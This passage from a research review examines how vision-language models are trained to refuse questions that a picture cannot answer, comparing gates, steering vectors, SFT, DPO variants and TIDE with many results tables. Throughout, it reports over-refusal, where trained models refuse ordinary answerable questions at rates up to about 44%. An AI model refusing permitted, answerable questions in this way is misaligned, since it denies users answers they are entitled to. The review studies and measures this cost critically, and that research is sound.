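| Model | Version | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | Both |
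|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 68.4% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| | Added vector | 39.7% | 77.1% | 28.4% |
| | Added vector and LoRA | 57.6% | 60.6% | 32.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | Original | 69.8% | 14.8% | 10.9% |
| | Added vector | 67.0% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| | Added vector and LoRA | 66.1% | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Ovis2-16B | Original | 69.6% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| | Added vector | 61.5% | 70.5% | 41.6% |
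| | Added vector and LoRA | 62.6% | 74.1% | 44.5% |

The loss of accuracy on answerable questions depends heavily on the VLM. With the added vector alone, LLaVA lost 29 points and InternVL3-8B lost 3. These losses include both false refusals and wrong answers, so they cannot be compared directly with a gate's specificity.

On 1,000 answerable multiple-choice questions from a general benchmark, SEED-Bench, the added vector lowered six models' scores by 3.5 to 12.5 points. The LoRA version lowered them by 1.2 to 6.1 points. Vardi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and propose adjusting it by mixing the added vector with random noise. For LLaVA on multiple-choice questions, a mixture with 30% noise recovered 2.6 points on the answerable questions but lowered the share of pairs with both questions right by 3.8 points.

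On MM-UPD, the main multiple-choice test, the LoRA version's specificity was 0.869 for LLaVA, 0.955 for InternVL3-8B and 0.981 for Ovis2-16B, and all three models refused at least 89% of the unanswerable questions. These figures are much higher than the gate's 0.521 on AbstainEQA, but the tests are very different. He and Chen found that a classifier given the question and options from MM-UPD, without the picture, could predict the label 90.2% of the time. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because options that don't fit the question are a flaw in the text itself. But a model can still score high on MM-UPD with little use of the picture.

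*CLIP-UP* tests something close to a rejection gate, a separate classifier that decides whether LLaVA may answer using only the correlation vectors, which measure image-question similarity. It over-refused badly. LLaVA with the classifier answered 35.2% of the answerable MM-UPD questions correctly, compared with 59.7% for LLaVA with the added vector. The test is strict, since an answer counts only if it is right for every ordering of the options. Even so, image-question similarity seems to be a poor basis for refusal unless the VLM can combine it with other information.

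In the other experiment, Vardi and colleagues replaced the correlation vectors with a constant, so training produced the same vector for every input. LLaVA then got both questions right in 45.3% of the MM-UPD pairs, compared with 51.2% for the full method and 4.9% with the same prompt and no added vector. Most of the gain therefore came from a vector with no information about the picture or the question. Vardi and colleagues suggest that this vector prompts the VLM to use information it already has, which fits He and Chen's finding that the hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

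Near-misses remain difficult. A picture of a kitchen will score high on overall similarity to "What colour is the toaster?" whether or not it shows a toaster, because toasters belong in kitchens. Vardi and colleagues tested their method on 250 pairs from TUBench, whose unanswerable questions relate to the picture and differ from answerable ones in small details. InternVL3-8B with the added vector refused 27.2% of the unanswerable questions, while the LoRA version, which had done better on RGQA, refused 5.2%. LLaVA with the added vector refused 74.8%, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 74.4% to 44.8%.

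## Fine-tuning the model itself and keeping its answers to ordinary questions

A rejection gate can block an answer, but the VLM behind it is still as likely to say a toaster is silver when the image has no toaster. Fine-tuning trains the VLM itself on refusal examples, so that it writes the refusal and can explain what is missing. Because this changes weights that also produce answers to ordinary questions, it can cause new wrong answers as well as false refusals.

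### One training item for each method

Researchers have used three main methods. This is what one training item could look like in each:

| Method | Picture and question | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Kitchen without a toaster: "What colour is the toaster?" | Write "There is no toaster in the picture" |
| R-tuning | Kitchen with a red kettle: "What colour is the kettle?" The model had answered "orange" | Write "I don't know" |
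| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Kitchen without a toaster: "What colour is the toaster?" | Prefer "There is no toaster in the picture" to "Silver" |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary training. The training data gives a refusal as the answer to each unanswerable question and keeps the correct answers to answerable ones.

R-tuning comes from work on text-only models. A developer asks the model every training question before fine-tuning, replaces the recorded answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and runs SFT on the result. This is meant to train the model to say so when it cannot work out an answer. But the picture in the example does show a red kettle, so the question is answerable and, by the definition used here, the item teaches a false refusal.

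DPO needs two responses to each question, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for one item is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log (p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log (p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change.

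The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to each other. Suppose the original model gives "silver" a probability of 60% and the refusal 1%, and training changes these to 6% and 2%. The ratio of the refusal's probability to that of "silver" has risen by a factor of 20, so the loss falls. But the refusal is still unlikely, and the model may now answer "white". The SFT loss would still be large, because it depends directly on the probability of the refusal.

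### An early warning from UNK-VQA

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three older models on the 7,000 training examples of *UNK-VQA*, then tested them again on VQA v2, the ordinary questions from which they had built it. UpDn and LXMERT choose an answer from a fixed list, while BLIP writes one. All three lost accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change on yes-or-no questions | Change on counting questions | Change on other questions |
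|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 62.7% | 39.2% | −22.5 points | −17.4 points | −26.0 points |
| LXMERT | 71.4% | 61.5% | −8.4 points | −13.4 points | −10.3 points |
| BLIP | 77.4% | 74.4% | −1.2 points | −3.1 points | −4.5 points |

Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the new examples, which are outliers relative to VQA v2. They also suggest that models that write their answers are more resilient than models that choose from a list. BLIP's small loss fits that idea, but BLIP was also pre-trained differently, and three models are too few to tell which difference explains the result.

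These losses in accuracy don't measure over-refusal, because accuracy counts a false refusal the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 answerable questions correctly and the other 30 incorrectly. If fine-tuning makes it refuse 15 of those 30, its accuracy stays at 70% while its false-refusal rate rises from 0 to 15%. Its accuracy could also fall to 55% with no false refusals, if fine-tuning made it answer 15 more questions incorrectly.

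UpDn probably forgot how to answer ordinary questions without learning to refuse unanswerable ones. On the *UNK-VQA* test set, it was right about whether to answer or refuse 45.2% of the time, but its final response was correct only 6.5% of the time. Correct refusals count towards both figures, so they made up at most 6.5% of the test, although about half the questions are unanswerable. Guo and colleagues tried triggering refusals in UpDn either with a separate classifier or by teaching the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers, as in outlier exposure. The two versions had exactly the same score for deciding when to refuse, as they would if neither ever refused.

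Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of LLaVA-1.6, a newer VLM. The version built on the Vicuna-13B language model improved from 48.2% to 58.0% at judging whether a question was answerable, and from 21.5% to 52.5% at giving the right answer or refusal. The version built on Mistral-7B got slightly worse at the first task, falling from 57.0% to 56.4%, but improved from 49.3% to 54.2% at the second. Guo and colleagues report no VQA v2 results for either version, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning made their answers to ordinary questions worse.

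### Mixing refusal data with ordinary data

Chandu and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to keep ordinary examples in the training mix. They combined their own dataset, called "uncertainty data" below, with the instruction data for LLaVA, a large set of ordinary questions and requests about pictures. Here is how the mix affected two VLMs:

| Model | Training data | VQA v2 | *UNK-VQA* | "Absurd" questions refused | AMBER |
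|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | No further training | 73.0 | 41.3 | 95.1% | 87.7 |
| | LLaVA data | 77.3 | 38.0 | 93.2% | 86.8 |
| | Uncertainty data | 69.8 | 60.7 | 99.6% | 81.3 |
| | Both | 77.3 | 59.7 | 99.2% | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA data | 76.9 | 36.6 | 47.4% | 84.6 |
| | Uncertainty data | 50.0 | 47.7 | 95.4% | 78.8 |
| | Both | 77.4 | 49.1 | 98.7% | 86.6 |

When trained on both refusal examples and ordinary questions from the LLaVA data, the two models kept nearly all of their gains on unanswerable questions and did no worse on VQA v2. Qwen-VL-Chat's VQA v2 score rose by more than four points, but the LLaVA data alone produced the same improvement, so the refusal examples don't explain it.

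LLaVA's fall to 50.0 looks much worse than Qwen-VL-Chat's fall to 69.8 because Qwen-VL-Chat had already learned to follow instructions, while Chandu and colleagues replaced LLaVA's instruction data altogether. LLaVA's low score therefore reflects the missing ordinary training as well as any damage from the refusals. Some of the fall could also come from the format of the answers, since VQA v2 rewards answers of a word or two, and GPT-4 wrote many of the answers in the uncertainty data.

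Half of the questions in the uncertainty data are answerable, but accuracy still fell when the LLaVA data was left out. Including as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones is therefore not enough to maintain accuracy on ordinary questions. The answerable questions also need to resemble the ones users will ask.

The "absurd" questions from the TDIUC dataset are all unanswerable because they ask about objects missing from the picture. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 95.1% of them before any further training, so they are poor evidence of what the training added. *UNK-VQA* is harder, and the best score on it is only 60.7.

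AMBER tests whether a model invents objects, attributes or relations. Qwen-VL-Chat lost 6.4 points on it with the uncertainty data alone and 1.8 points with both kinds of data. Chandu and colleagues suspect that their data had too few refusals about the attributes and relations of absent objects. Another possibility is that a model trained to refuse questions about absent toasters also refuses AMBER's yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a toaster?", instead of answering "no". Counting the refusals on AMBER would show which explanation is right. LLaVA scored two points higher on AMBER with both kinds of data than with its usual data.

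### How the three methods compared

Chandu and colleagues also used Qwen-VL-Chat to compare SFT, R-tuning and DPO on their own test set. The model's F1 for refusals was 66.1% before training on the uncertainty data. After training, it was 85.5% with SFT, 85.8% with R-tuning and 74.3% with DPO. Turning the model's least confident answers into refusals, without any training, gave 73.4%, about as good as DPO.

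SFT also made the model's confidence more accurate. For refusals, calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.79 to 0.31 with SFT but only to 0.78 with DPO.

DPO may have worked less well because of how Chandu and colleagues built their preference pairs. They used the two answers from each pair of questions as the preferred and rejected responses. That works for an edited picture, where the question stays the same and the model learns to prefer a refusal to "red". But the pairs GPT-4 wrote from captions contain two different questions. For "How much did the kettle cost?", the rejected response might be "boiling water", the answer to "What is the kettle used for?" The model can learn to reject that response because it doesn't fit the question, without learning about missing evidence. A plausible guess at the price would be a much more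 useful response to reject.

R-tuning on the LLaVA data alone, which contains none of the uncertainty questions, raised F1 to 71.4%, compared with 61.6% for SFT on the same data. So relabelling the model's own mistakes teaches some refusal, but much less than examples of unanswerable questions do.

None of this shows which method best preserves ordinary answers, because Chandu and colleagues report the VQA v2 and AMBER tests only for SFT.

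### Refusing what the model does not know

Wang and colleagues do measure refusals on ordinary questions. Their method, InBoL, teaches a model to refuse in two situations: when the picture lacks the answer and when the model is unlikely to find it. They estimate how likely the model is to be right as follows:

1. They put each ordinary training question to the original model several times.
2. A program checks whether each response contains the correct answer. A language model rechecks the responses that fail, because "the United Kingdom" may be as good as "England".
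3. The share of correct responses becomes the confidence score c.
4. Questions with high scores count as known and those with low scores as unknown, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2. Those in between count as mixed.

If the model names a kettle's colour correctly in nine of ten attempts, the question counts as known, and the model should answer it. If it succeeds only once in ten attempts on another picture, the question counts as unknown, and the model should refuse. Wang and colleagues give unanswerable questions a score of 0, so these also count as unknown.

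The first stage, called IDK-IT, is supervised fine-tuning on about 11,000 examples. It teaches the model to answer known questions correctly and refuse unknown ones, and it leaves out mixed questions. It is close to R-tuning with a stricter standard for what counts as a mistake.

The second stage, confidence-aware DPO (CA-DPO), uses about 24,000 preference pairs. For known questions, the model learns to prefer the correct answer to a refusal, which is a direct penalty on over-refusal. For unknown questions, it learns to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. Each mixed question has two pairs, and the confidence score divides the weight between them:

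loss = −average of [ c × f(correct over wrong) + (1 − c) × f(refusal over wrong) ]

Here f is the log σ term from the DPO loss. If the model is right seven times in ten, the pair that favours the correct answer gets 70% of the weight.

Wang and colleagues compared both stages with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which every ordinary question keeps its correct answer and only unanswerable questions are paired with refusals. AOKVQA, GQA and MMMU contain ordinary questions with recorded answers, and MMMU's are college-level. BeyondVisQA contains questions that need information from outside the image.

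| LLaVA-1.5 version | AOKVQA accuracy | AOKVQA refusals | GQA accuracy | GQA refusals | MMMU refusals | BeyondVisQA refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 78.6% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| 7B, SFT | 74.3% | 3.5% | 59.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 56.0% |
| 7B, IDK-IT | 55.5% | 36.2% | 50.5% | 23.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| 7B, CA-DPO | 72.2% | 17.6% | 60.4% | 13.0% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
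| 13B, original | 79.0% | 0.0% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| 13B, SFT | 77.8% | 2.6% | 61.3% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 68.8% |
| 13B, IDK-IT | 63.9% | 23.1% | 52.3% | 19.2% | 74.3% | 79.5% |
| 13B, CA-DPO | 73.9% | 15.6% | 59.7% | 13.8% | 41.8% | 72.5% |

CA-DPO slightly raised the 7B model's accuracy on GQA, although the model now refused 13% of the questions. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these refusals.

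CA-DPO's refusals were better targeted than IDK-IT's. On AOKVQA, CA-DPO cut the 7B model's wrong answers from 21.4% to 10.1% of all questions and lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points. With IDK-IT, the model refused twice as often. Its wrong answers fell only a little further, to 8.3%, but its accuracy dropped by 23.1 points, so most of the additional refusals replaced answers that would have been right.

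The treatment of mixed questions also affects how often the model refuses. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO to teach the 7B model to prefer refusals to wrong answers on mixed questions, it refused 29.5% of questions on average across the outside tests. When they taught it to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, it refused 18.6%. Weighting by confidence gave a refusal rate of 26.4% and the best overall score for the 7B model, but its advantage over ordinary DPO with the same pairs was much smaller for the 13B model.

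That overall score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects 2p − 1 points from answering, so it scores better on average by refusing whenever p is below 0.5, even if the picture plainly shows the answer. On AOKVQA, the original 7B model scores 57.1, compared with 62.1 after CA-DPO and 52.1 after plain SFT. But SFT looks much better if the aim is to refuse only when the picture lacks the answer, because it made about a fifth as many false refusals as CA-DPO.

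Wang and colleagues' claim that InBoL improves refusals "without noticeably compromising the model's helpfulness" is fair for GQA but not for MMMU, where CA-DPO made the 7B model refuse more than half of the questions and lowered its accuracy from 34.7% to 19.7%. The original model got about two thirds of the MMMU questions wrong, though, and a user might reasonably prefer no answer to a guess. But the user can't tell from "Sorry, I can't help with that" whether the picture or the model lacks the information. Wang and colleagues found that a small classifier could distinguish the two cases from the model's internal representations, so a future version might be able to include the reason in its refusal.

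### High refusal rates without ordinary questions

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three newer VLMs on 10,000 examples from MoHoBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, and tested them on 900 others. They compared SFT and DPO with ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training, and SimPO, which learns from preferences without comparing the model to its original version.

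They asked each question with no instruction about refusing. The table gives the share of questions refused, followed by the share of responses that mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer:

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 1.8% | 26.6% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 2.4% |
| SFT | 87.7% / 27.9% | 90.3% / 17.1% | 94.9% / 17.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% / 33.2% | 87.3% / 13.4% | 94.2% / 22.3% |
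| DPO | 40.4% / 2.1% | 31.1% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% / 2.8% | 27.7% / 1.7% | 38.9% / 2.6% |

SFT and ORPO, the two methods with a supervised term, produced high refusal rates in every model. SimPO had little effect. DPO barely affected InternVL3-8B but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse almost nine in ten questions, so a DPO recipe that works on one VLM may fail on another.

When Suresh and colleagues told InternVL3-8B, before any fine-tuning, to refuse if the picture lacked enough evidence, it refused 65.4% of the questions, more than twice as many as the DPO model refused without the instruction. With the same instruction, the SFT and ORPO models refused at least 96.7%.

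The mixed responses make these rates look better than they are. A response such as "The picture shows no toaster, but it is probably silver" still gives the user an unsupported answer. With the instruction, InternVL3-2B refused 99.7% of the questions after SFT, but 277 of its 900 responses were mixed. The language model that judged them had labelled at least 274 of those as refusals. Counting mixed responses as answers would lower the refusal rate to about 69%. Suresh and colleagues repeated their comparisons without the mixed responses and found that training still increased refusals substantially.

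They tested for over-refusal in two ways. First, they asked every trained model to "Explain what is in the image" for 176 pictures. No model refused, which suggests that the true refusal rate for such requests is below about 2%. Second, they tested the models on 650 MMMU questions, where accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, but the uncertainty is considerable. After SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 42 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 28 it had previously missed, and the plausible range for its change in accuracy extends to a loss of almost 5 points.

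These tests show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but they provide little evidence about the kettle question. The prompt "Explain what is in the image" is very different from the questions in MoHoBench, so a model could learn to refuse every short question about a detail of a picture and still describe all 176 pictures. MMMU's questions are academic and in a different style. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching answerable questions, so the false-refusal rate that matters most here is unknown.

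### What each method does to answerable questions

The methods differ most in how they treat answerable questions that the model gets wrong. The last column gives false refusals where someone has measured them. The ranges for Wang and colleagues cover AOKVQA and GQA at both model sizes.

| Method | Model usually right | Model usually wrong | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (Wang and colleagues) | Give the correct answer | Give the correct answer | 1.7% to 3.5% |
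| R-tuning (Chandu and colleagues) | Give the correct answer | Refuse | Not reported |
| IDK-IT (Wang and colleagues) | Give the correct answer | Refuse | 19.2% to 36.2% |
| DPO (Chandu and colleagues) | Prefer the answer to a refusal | Prefer the answer to a refusal | Not reported |
| CA-DPO (Wang and colleagues) | Prefer the correct answer to a refusal | Prefer a refusal to a wrong answer | 13.0% to 17.6% |
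| SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO (Suresh and colleagues) | Apparently no such examples | Apparently no such examples | None on image descriptions, not measured on questions |

R-tuning and IDK-IT are likely to over-refuse because their training targets include refusals to questions that the picture answers. The model can't identify exactly which of these questions it would get wrong, so it also refuses some that it would get right. CA-DPO limits over-refusal by penalising refusals to questions the model can answer correctly, but it doesn't remove the cause.

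Plain SFT avoids the cause of these false refusals, but the model also refuses fewer unanswerable questions, and how many fewer depends on the model. For the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate on BeyondVisQA was 11.8 points higher with CA-DPO than with SFT, and the false-refusal rate was 10 to 14 points higher. For the 13B version, the refusal rate on BeyondVisQA was only 3.8 points higher, but the false-refusal rate was still 12 to 13 points higher. A developer who wants refusals only for missing visual evidence should therefore probably start with SFT and mix in plenty of ordinary questions, as Chandu and colleagues did.

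The evidence for that advice is thin because Wang and colleagues used one family of VLMs from 2023, and BeyondVisQA is not made of near-misses. SFT also produced mixed responses more often than the other methods in InternVL3-8B, one of the newer models that Suresh and colleagues trained. Rerunning their four methods with each unanswerable question paired with a nearly identical answerable one would show whether SFT still causes so few false refusals.

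## Matching the training examples to the refusals wanted

A model that refuses "What colour is the toaster?" for a kitchen without a toaster may still answer when its camera is covered, or when a program sends it the wrong photograph. Users and software will produce failures that no developer listed, so it matters how far refusals learned from one kind of example carry over to another. Ahmed and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. After proving that ordinary training does not constrain a model's output when the image is missing or mismatched, they built a training method on that result and tested which examples it needs.

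### Answers about a picture that is not there

The failure being studied is a mirage, Asadi and colleagues' term for an answer given as if a blank or wrong image supported it. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given an all-black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, and it answered the upper right quadrant. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, the model invents a detail of a relevant picture. If the model points out that the image is blank, or describes what a wrong image actually shows, the response is not a mirage.

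The training method is TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). It presents each question with four images. For the kettle question, they could be these:

| Image | Example | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The kitchen with the red kettle | "Red" |
| Blank | A black rectangle | A refusal that says the image is blank |
| Same-domain wrong | A household photograph with no kettle | A refusal that says the image does not show what the question asks about |
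| Other-domain wrong | A chest X-ray | The same refusal as for the same-domain wrong image |

The questions come from ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, scanned documents, photographs of signs and labels, and video frames. The training set has 3,000 questions with four images each, for a total of 12,000 examples. The main test has 1,000 other questions, also with four images each, and shares no images with the training set.

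### What the loss covers and what the theorem covers

TIDE trains in two stages, and the later one, which teaches the refusals, does most of the work. Its loss is

loss = ¼ × average of [ −log p(A | Q, real) − log p(R₀ | Q, blank) − log p(R₁ | Q, same-domain wrong) − log p(R₁ | Q, other-domain wrong) ]

Here A is the recorded answer to the question Q, R₀ is the refusal for a blank image, and R₁ is the refusal for a wrong image. The term with A is the ordinary training loss, and the other three penalize the model for answering "silver" when the image is a black rectangle. This stage trains only small LoRA matrices in the language model.

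The stage before it addresses a different weakness of ordinary training, which is that a model can ignore the image at little cost. Ahmed and colleagues define the advantage of an image v as the amount by which it makes the correct answer more likely than a blank image does:

advantage(v) = log p(A | Q, v) − log p(A | Q, blank)

They then compare the real image with K − 1 wrong ones:

contrast loss = −average of log [ exp(advantage(real)) ÷ sum of exp(advantage(v)) over all K images ]

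When K is 5, a model that ignores the image gives all five images the same advantage, so the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is log 5, or 1.61. If a model instead gives "red" a probability of 0.9 for the real kitchen and 0.1 for each of the four wrong images, the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 1.3 and the loss falls to 0.37. More generally, the theorem shows that if images carry any information about the answers, a model that ignores them cannot minimise the ordinary loss plus a positive multiple of the contrast loss.

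However, a model can satisfy the contrast and still produce mirages. The probability of "red" for a blank image occurs in every advantage and cancels out, so the contrast does not constrain what the model answers when the image is blank. The contrast also rewards a difference between the images rather than a refusal, so a model that gives "red" a probability of 0.1 for a wrong image may give "silver" the other 0.9.

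The theorem also covers a different contrast from the one in TIDE, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. TIDE's contrast stage uses cosine similarity to compare the model's representation of the question with its representation of each of five images. It does not use an answer, and it adjusts only the projector. In a preliminary study, Ahmed and colleagues trained the theorem's contrast, and the mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%, as judged by a language model that was given each response without the image or the question.

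The contrast stage also seems to contribute little. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one comparison on 500 development questions, the full method had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false-refusal rate of 29.2%, while the refusal stage alone had rates of 6.1% and 22.2%. The theorem is right about what the ordinary loss fails to reward, but the case for TIDE depends on its training examples.

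### Fewer mirages, more false refusals

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten models, training some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. The original models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%, and every configuration improved. Larger models began with fewer mirages but still produced them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL started at 28.1% and fell to 10.1%.

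The improvement depends heavily on the kind of image. These are the averages for four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Other-domain wrong | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Same-domain wrong | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Real | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

TIDE nearly eliminated mirages for blank images, which a model can recognise without reading the question. It removed only about a third of the mirages for same-domain wrong images, which are the closest of the three image types to a near-miss.

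A language model judged the responses using a caption of each image, and it was too strict. On 420 responses that people also labelled, it flagged 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the responses it flagged were mirages. The improvement from training still appears in the human labels, which give one model a mirage rate of 39.4% before training and 11.8% after, compared with the judge's 44.8% and 13.9%.

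The false-refusal rate averaged 14.8% but ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four seeds. With InternVL3-8B, one seed gave a mirage rate of 13.5% and a false-refusal rate of 6.2%, while another gave 2.9% and 44.3%. The model trained with the latter seed answered only 35.9% of the answerable questions correctly, down from 52.9% before training. For Qwen, the seeds differ mostly in how readily the model refuses, which a developer can adjust after training.

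The same-domain images may be one cause. Each question appears equally often with its real image and with a wrong one from the same domain. If the model cannot tell the two apart, its loss is lowest when it refuses both with a probability of 50%, so chance variation in training could push it toward refusing or answering both. Consistent with this, the version in the preliminary study with only the refusal stage had a higher false-refusal rate in domains where its same-domain mirage rate was higher (a rank correlation of 0.82 across ten domains, with only 39 questions per domain). It refused 49% of the answerable pathology questions and none of those about text in photographs.

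Some of the labels may also be part of the problem. The question "Is there a fracture?" can be answered from another patient's chest X-ray, although the answer is about the wrong person. That question is answerable by the definition used for the kettle and the toaster, and only a record of whose X-ray it is could justify a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues audited the 3,000 same-domain training pairs and found only 2 that plausibly had this problem, which seems low for a dataset with many yes-or-no questions about X-rays and pathology slides. Their human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to same-domain images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

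### New subjects and new pictures

Refusals learned in nine domains carry over to the tenth. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the refusal stage ten times, each time leaving out one domain and then testing the model on that domain. The average mirage rate over three seeds was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten domains. The rates were highest for the two sets of chest X-rays, where a wrong image looks most like the right one.

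The full method also worked on MMStar, an external test of general visual questions, without further training. Mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on the real images was 56.7%, compared with 56.3% for the original model. This shows that refusal carries over to new questions and pictures. But MMStar's wrong inputs were again blank images, images from the same domain and images from other domains, so the result doesn't show whether refusal carries over to new reasons for refusing.

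A test with blurred pictures comes closer to that. As the blur increased, a model trained with the refusal stage alone went from refusing 22.2% of the questions about real images to 74.8%. No training example was blurred, so the model had learned something about missing detail beyond recognising black rectangles. The figures do not separate questions that the blur made unanswerable from those a person could still answer.

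On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, TIDE made no clear difference (56.7% correct, compared with 56.2% without it). The model became much better at rejecting irrelevant pictures but not detectably better at reading relevant ones.

### What fine-tuning adds to a gate

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and reject bad inputs before it answers. Ahmed and colleagues tried eight published detectors as gates on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The strongest were SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, and a small classifier that reads the VLM's hidden states, much like the gate in *Semantic Flip*. These are the results on the development questions for one seed:

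| System | Mirages | False refusals | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state gate | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

The gates matched TIDE on mirages, but TIDE gave more correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a gate can only discard answers, whereas fine-tuning can also change them. Part of the advantage may be unrelated to refusal, because TIDE's training includes 3,000 correct answers from the same ten domains. Fine-tuning on those alone raised the model's accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2% under a separate scoring method. A fairer comparison would use a gate on a model fine-tuned on the same correct answers.

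Because it is a gate, that rival would let through every mirage the model produces on the inputs it accepts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest initial mirage rate of the ten models, which made it the easiest to protect. When Ahmed and colleagues also put the SigLIP gate on the other models and set it to match TIDE's false-refusal rate, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 configurations, and the gate had clearly fewer in 1.

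Prompting made the model refuse too many answerable questions. An instruction to refuse when necessary lowered the mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model refused 38.0% of answerable questions. Asking it to judge the image before answering lowered the mirage rate to 0.8% but raised false refusals to 71.4%.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, labels an answer as mirage-like if it does not seem to depend on the image, and trains classifiers to predict that label from the model's internal representations. Ahmed and colleagues used the classifiers as a gate and got a mirage rate of 13.1%, compared with 6.4% for TIDE's refusal stage under the same judge, which read only the responses. The comparison is a little unfair because the *Mirage Probes* label concerns whether the answer depends on the image, not whether the image contains enough information to answer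 the question.

The SigLIP gate is unlikely to do as well on near-misses such as the toaster question. An overall matching score is enough to reject a household photograph paired with a question about a lesion, but it is a poor measure of whether a question can be answered when the picture is relevant to it.

### Which training examples do the work

Ahmed and colleagues then retrained the refusal stage on different sets of examples, keeping the number of training steps the same. Each row below is a separate model, tested on the same 500 development questions:

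| Training examples | All mirages | Blank | Same-domain wrong | Other-domain wrong | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Real images only | 96.4% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Real and blank | 61.1% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Real and same-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Real and other-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
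| Real and both wrong kinds | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Real, blank and random wrong images | 5.8% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Real images, some with generic unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning on real images alone more than doubled the mirage rate. The recorded answers are typically a few tokens long, and a reply such as "red" leaves no room to mention that the picture is black. Prompting the original model to give a direct answer had a similar effect, raising its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning for short answers can therefore make a model answer questions it used to refuse.

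The model trained on real and blank images refused every blank image but answered almost every question paired with a wrong image, so it seems to have learned to detect black rectangles. Training on same-domain wrong images transferred well to other-domain images, with a mirage rate of 5.0%. Training on other-domain images transferred less well to same-domain images, where the rate was 47.8%. Neither kind of training did much to reduce mirages on blank images.

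Random wrong images worked as well as matched ones. Ahmed and colleagues rightly conclude only that their experiment does not show similar images to be necessary. If the ten domains are about equally common, a tenth of the randomly drawn images would still come from the same domain as the question, and a few hundred similar images may be enough. The matched images were also other images from the same dataset rather than edited copies of the original, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether careful removals like the erased kettle are worth the effort.

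The row with generic unanswerable questions is the important control. Its training set has the same answers, number of examples and refusal wording, but no blank or wrong images. The 9,000 examples that replace them pair a real image with a question no picture can answer, such as who took it, when, or what happened next. The model still produced mirages for 77.3% of blank and wrong images, so learning to produce refusals was not enough. With two further seeds, the rate stayed between 77.3% and 80.7%.

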